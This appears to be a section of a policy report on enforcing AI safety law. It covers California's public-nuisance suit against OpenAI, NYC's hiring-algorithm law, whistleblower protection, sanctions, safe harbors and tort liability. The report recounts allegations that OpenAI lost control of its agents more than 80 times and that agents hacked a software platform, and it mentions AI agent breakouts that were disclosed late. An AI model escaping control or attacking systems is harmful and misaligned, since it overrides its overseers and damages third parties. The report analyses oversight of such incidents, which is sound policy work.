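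The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs cite SB 53. SB 53 could still apply indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state penalize a business practice that breaks another statute. But the older laws suit Attorney General Bonta better, because SB 53 reportedly didn't cover the attack and the only remedy in its penalty clause is money. Under the older laws, a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests models. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

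The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it monitored its models closely, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

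OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The company also told the Associated Press that it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the attack. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

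The suit is about hacking, but both of its legal theories could apply to biology. A developer that advertised rigorous biological testing but ran sham tests could face the deception claim before anyone was hurt. A developer could avoid that claim fairly easily by making its public statements vaguer. A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on what a company promised, so it is harder to avoid through careful wording. But in California's lead paint litigation, the courts held manufacturers liable for promoting the paint while knowing of the hazard. If judges required similar knowledge in AI cases, Marlow would have another reason not to run a test that might reveal a danger.

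Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit could lead to court-ordered safeguards and, through the exchange of evidence before trial, to a fuller account of what happened. That account could be more valuable than the safeguards in the long run, because officials can't design good testing rules without knowing how companies test now. If OpenAI settles early, the public may never see it.

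Alabama issued its own subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and Myrow reports that 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition statute. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions bioweapons among the dangers. Private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general doesn't have to do.

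The state investigations began because Hugging Face noticed an attack and reported it. No victim would report a weak biological test, so officials would need staff who know how to look for one. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, report that Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". He would also need biologists for biosecurity cases.

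A court could also weaken the duties behind SB 53's penalties. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging a separate California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals ruling could undo disclosure requirements across the country. In a commentary on the case, Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have complied with the same law without suing. A broad ruling would probably do more damage to California's approach, which relies on published documents, than to a law that required safe results.

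### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has tried regulating algorithms through disclosure, with small fines and very little inspection. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent). The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether their tools fall under it. An employer that has published nothing may use no such tool, or may have decided its tool doesn't count. The researchers called this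 "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits scored above a common warning line for discrimination, possibly because employers with worse results had decided the law didn't apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, was more damning. The responsible city agency relied mainly on complaints and received two in about two years. It also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

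Neither study can separate the effect of small fines from that of vague scope or weak inspection. But the gap between one case and 17 shows that an agency can find very little because it isn't looking properly. Complaints were also a poor way to detect violations, since a rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision. The public knows even less about a developer's biological tests.

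SB 53 has a clearer scope because computing power and revenue determine which developers must publish a framework, so a missing framework is easy to spot. But a developer still decides whether its model has crossed a biological threshold. If it reports in a system card that the model hasn't, the model may be safe, the test may have been weak, or the developer may have interpreted the threshold generously. Outsiders can't easily tell which, so they have much the same problem as the students in New York.

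### What incident deadlines add

Officials can check whether a company met a reporting deadline without understanding biology. They may struggle to judge a laboratory trial, but they can easily see that a report due on day 15 arrived on day 40. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, and disclosed some only after independent researchers found them. If the law covers an incident, such a delay is itself a violation, however the company handled the underlying problem.

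When a reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report than a careful one. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. New York's 72-hour rule leaves less room for such delays but still depends on the company having the facts.

In biology, the larger problem is which incidents companies must report. Suppose Marlow's biological filter fails for a month, or a vetted researcher sells her account to a stranger. SB 53 wouldn't require Marlow to report either event if no harm followed, although officials would learn more from ten such failures than from a decade without an attack. In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models, and said it would lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain". A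 similar promise about biological incidents would cover more than the law does, but the company making it could abandon it at any time.

Incident reports in California also stay mostly private. The Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law, along with employees' reports and companies' summaries of risks from internal use. Reporting therefore makes officials more likely to learn of a failure, but adds less to the risk of public embarrassment, which made up most of Marlow's potential loss.

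### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal a sham test even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose 30 people at Marlow know that its biological tests can't find the danger, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 26 percent. If legal protection doubles each person's chance to 2 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 45 percent. If Marlow divides the work so that only five people understand the problem, that chance falls below 10 percent even with the protection.

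SB 53 protects "covered employees", whom the National Law Review describes as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can sue over retaliation themselves and ask a court for a quick temporary order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, companies must also let employees report concerns anonymously, update them every month on the progress of their reports, and brief company leaders, including directors, every quarter. The briefings could matter a lot for biosecurity, because a director who has received a scientist's warning can't later claim that nobody told her. If she ignores it, shareholders have better evidence of bad faith.

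The protection has two gaps. First, it excludes contractors, although outside specialists do much of the biological red-teaming. Legislators removed contractors late in the process, according to the California Assembly (2025), whereas the EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors and their staff. Second, it covers employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A scientist who reports that Marlow's promised test proves nothing may struggle to meet either condition.

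SB 53 also offers no reward for whistleblowers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about 17 percent of them. In health care, where the False Claims Act often pays people who report false claims for government money, the share was 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but rewards plausibly explain much of the gap, since whistleblowers frequently lose their jobs.

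A laboratory manager who knows that her university lied about following NSTM-6 could sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. SB 53 offers no comparable incentive to a biologist at an AI company. Rewards would attract some weak claims, but officials could screen these out more easily than they could detect a sham test from outside. Bonta has publicly asked anyone with information relevant to the OpenAI case to contact his office, according to the Los Angeles Times, so his investigators evidently consider insiders useful.

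### Graduated sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate only if a company doesn't cooperate. They pictured the sanctions as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with advice or a warning. Civil penalties are the next level up, followed by criminal penalties and, at the top, loss of the license to operate. If the company starts cooperating, the regulator moves back down.

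They reasoned that companies have mixed motives. Some managers want to do the right thing, and treating them as criminals makes them resentful and secretive. Others comply only when it serves their interests, and will exploit a regulator who never goes beyond persuasion. The regulator often can't tell which kind it is dealing with, so it starts by assuming good faith and lets the company's behavior guide the next step. Mild sanctions work because the company knows that severe ones could follow.

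American biosecurity rules have only parts of this pyramid. SB 53 allows smaller penalties for smaller violations but caps each penalty at $1 million. NSTM-6, by contrast, prescribes an immediate loss of funding, which is so drastic for a large university that an agency may hesitate to impose it over one laboratory's order. The AI Act comes closest to a full pyramid, since the Commission can move from informal talks to a binding request, a fine and finally withdrawal from the market.

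A sensible regulator might start by privately warning Marlow about a weak biological test and giving it 30 days to replace the test. If Marlow refused, the regulator could impose a fine, then make the company pay for an outside monitor, and finally suspend access to the model's advanced biological abilities. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach relies on repeated dealings with a company, which give the regulator time to learn. If the model was already giving strangers serious help with a weapon, the regulator should suspend access to those abilities before discussing the problem with Marlow.

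Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", under which each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves or rejects them, and breaking an approved rule is an offense. SB 53 follows this model but doesn't require an agency to approve the rules. Escalating the sanctions therefore only forces Marlow to follow its own rules, which may be worthless.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) tested when companies keep promises to police their own compliance. They studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had made this commitment. Those facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor record.

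The result fits Ayres and Braithwaite's argument fairly well. Frequent inspection helped, but threatened facilities seem to have made promises mainly to end the threat. Regulators didn't assign inspections or threats at random, so other differences between the facilities could explain part of the pattern. The result is still the best reason to think that California would gain more by hiring people to examine biological tests than by only raising SB 53's maximum penalty. It also suggests that a developer that has broken several commitments shouldn't get another chance to regulate itself.

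### Side effects of heavy penalties

Raising the penalty can make companies look less carefully for their own violations. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out that a company's internal monitoring deters employees from breaking the law but also produces evidence that the government can use against the company. If the penalty is the same whether or not the company monitored, raising it can make the risk from that evidence outweigh the benefit of deterrence. An AI developer faces the same conflict when it audits its own filter logs.

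Heavy penalties also encourage defensive paperwork when they punish companies for breaking their own promises. If California raised the maximum penalty for violating a safety framework to $500 million, Marlow's lawyers would delete every promise they could, leaving a framework that was easy to follow. The same penalty for lying to an auditor or skipping a legally required test wouldn't have that effect, because Marlow couldn't escape it by promising less. The largest penalties should therefore apply to duties that the company didn't write.

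The burden on smaller firms depends on how the fine is calculated. California's $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million line, but only about 0.002 percent for one with $47 billion. In Europe, the €15 million alternative could in principle be 30 percent of turnover for a developer with €50 million. A pure percentage would treat companies of different sizes more evenly, but a small firm with a dangerous model could then break the rules quite cheaply. For such a firm, the power to restrict the model matters more than the fine.

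### Safe harbors for companies that report

A safe harbor can restore the incentive to look for problems, but how much protection a company needs depends on how likely officials are to find the violation anyway. Suppose Marlow discovers a violation that carries a $100 million penalty, and there is a 10 percent chance that anyone else will find it. Staying silent has an expected cost of $10 million, so a company that cares only about money will report the violation only if the law cuts the penalty by more than 90 percent. If the chance of discovery were 40 percent, a cut of just over 60 percent would be enough, so better outside detection lets the government offer smaller cuts.

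Publicity can discourage a company from reporting. If disclosure also did $50 million of damage to Marlow's reputation, a public report would cost the company at least that much, even if the state waived the entire penalty. Silence would have an expected cost of $15 million, so Marlow would stay silent. A confidential report could avoid most of the reputational loss, which is a good argument for SB 53's exemption of such reports from the public records law. Officials could still publish the details if a company didn't fix the problem.

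The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run a safe harbor of this kind since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, it waives the punitive part of a penalty if a company finds a violation through its own auditing, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies using the policy improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and that inspectors then spent less time on them. The study doesn't prove that the policy caused the improvement, since companies preparing to clean up may have been more willing to report violations.

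The conditions in the EPA's policy would suit biosecurity well. Marlow could report a failed filter without facing a punitive fine if its own staff found the failure and fixed it by a deadline. It would still have to pay back any money it saved by neglecting the filter, so it wouldn't profit from the neglect. Marlow couldn't use the policy twice for the same weakness.

Companies have asked for a different kind of protection, based on joining a program. In a letter about California's planned rules, OpenAI (2025) argued that states should encourage developers to work with national bodies, which can do testing that requires sensitive information and national security expertise. OpenAI is right about the expertise, and a single thorough federal test would be better than several weak state ones. But if California treated a testing agreement as compliance, a developer could sign one, do badly on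 the biological tests and keep the protection. A state could reasonably accept a passed federal test in place of its own, but not an agreement to be tested.

### Liability for actual harm

Lawsuits by victims avoid some of the problems of judging companies by their paperwork, because they concern an actual injury, however polished the company's safety framework is. Courts are already considering how far an AI company is responsible for what its users do. People who say they were harmed have filed more than 30 suits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, according to Reuters. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. A suit over a biological attack would raise a similar question, and the plaintiffs would also face the difficulty of proving that the attacker couldn't have learned the same things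 elsewhere.

Liability deters companies least when the potential disaster is largest. A company can't pay more than it is worth, and insurance may not cover the rest. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites a November 2026 securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. If so, the threat of being sued after an epidemic deters a developer little more than the threat of bankruptcy already does.

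*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could have caused an uninsurable disaster. Companies would then pay for the risk they took while they still can. Weil would also require them to carry insurance. Some hacking incidents might already qualify as smaller cases. In biology, such a case might be a failed attempt or an accident that injured a few people, but these are so rare that a developer could run a serious risk for years without being taken to court. Regulators would then have to rely on fines for weak testing and missing safeguards, which they can impose even if no one has been hurt.
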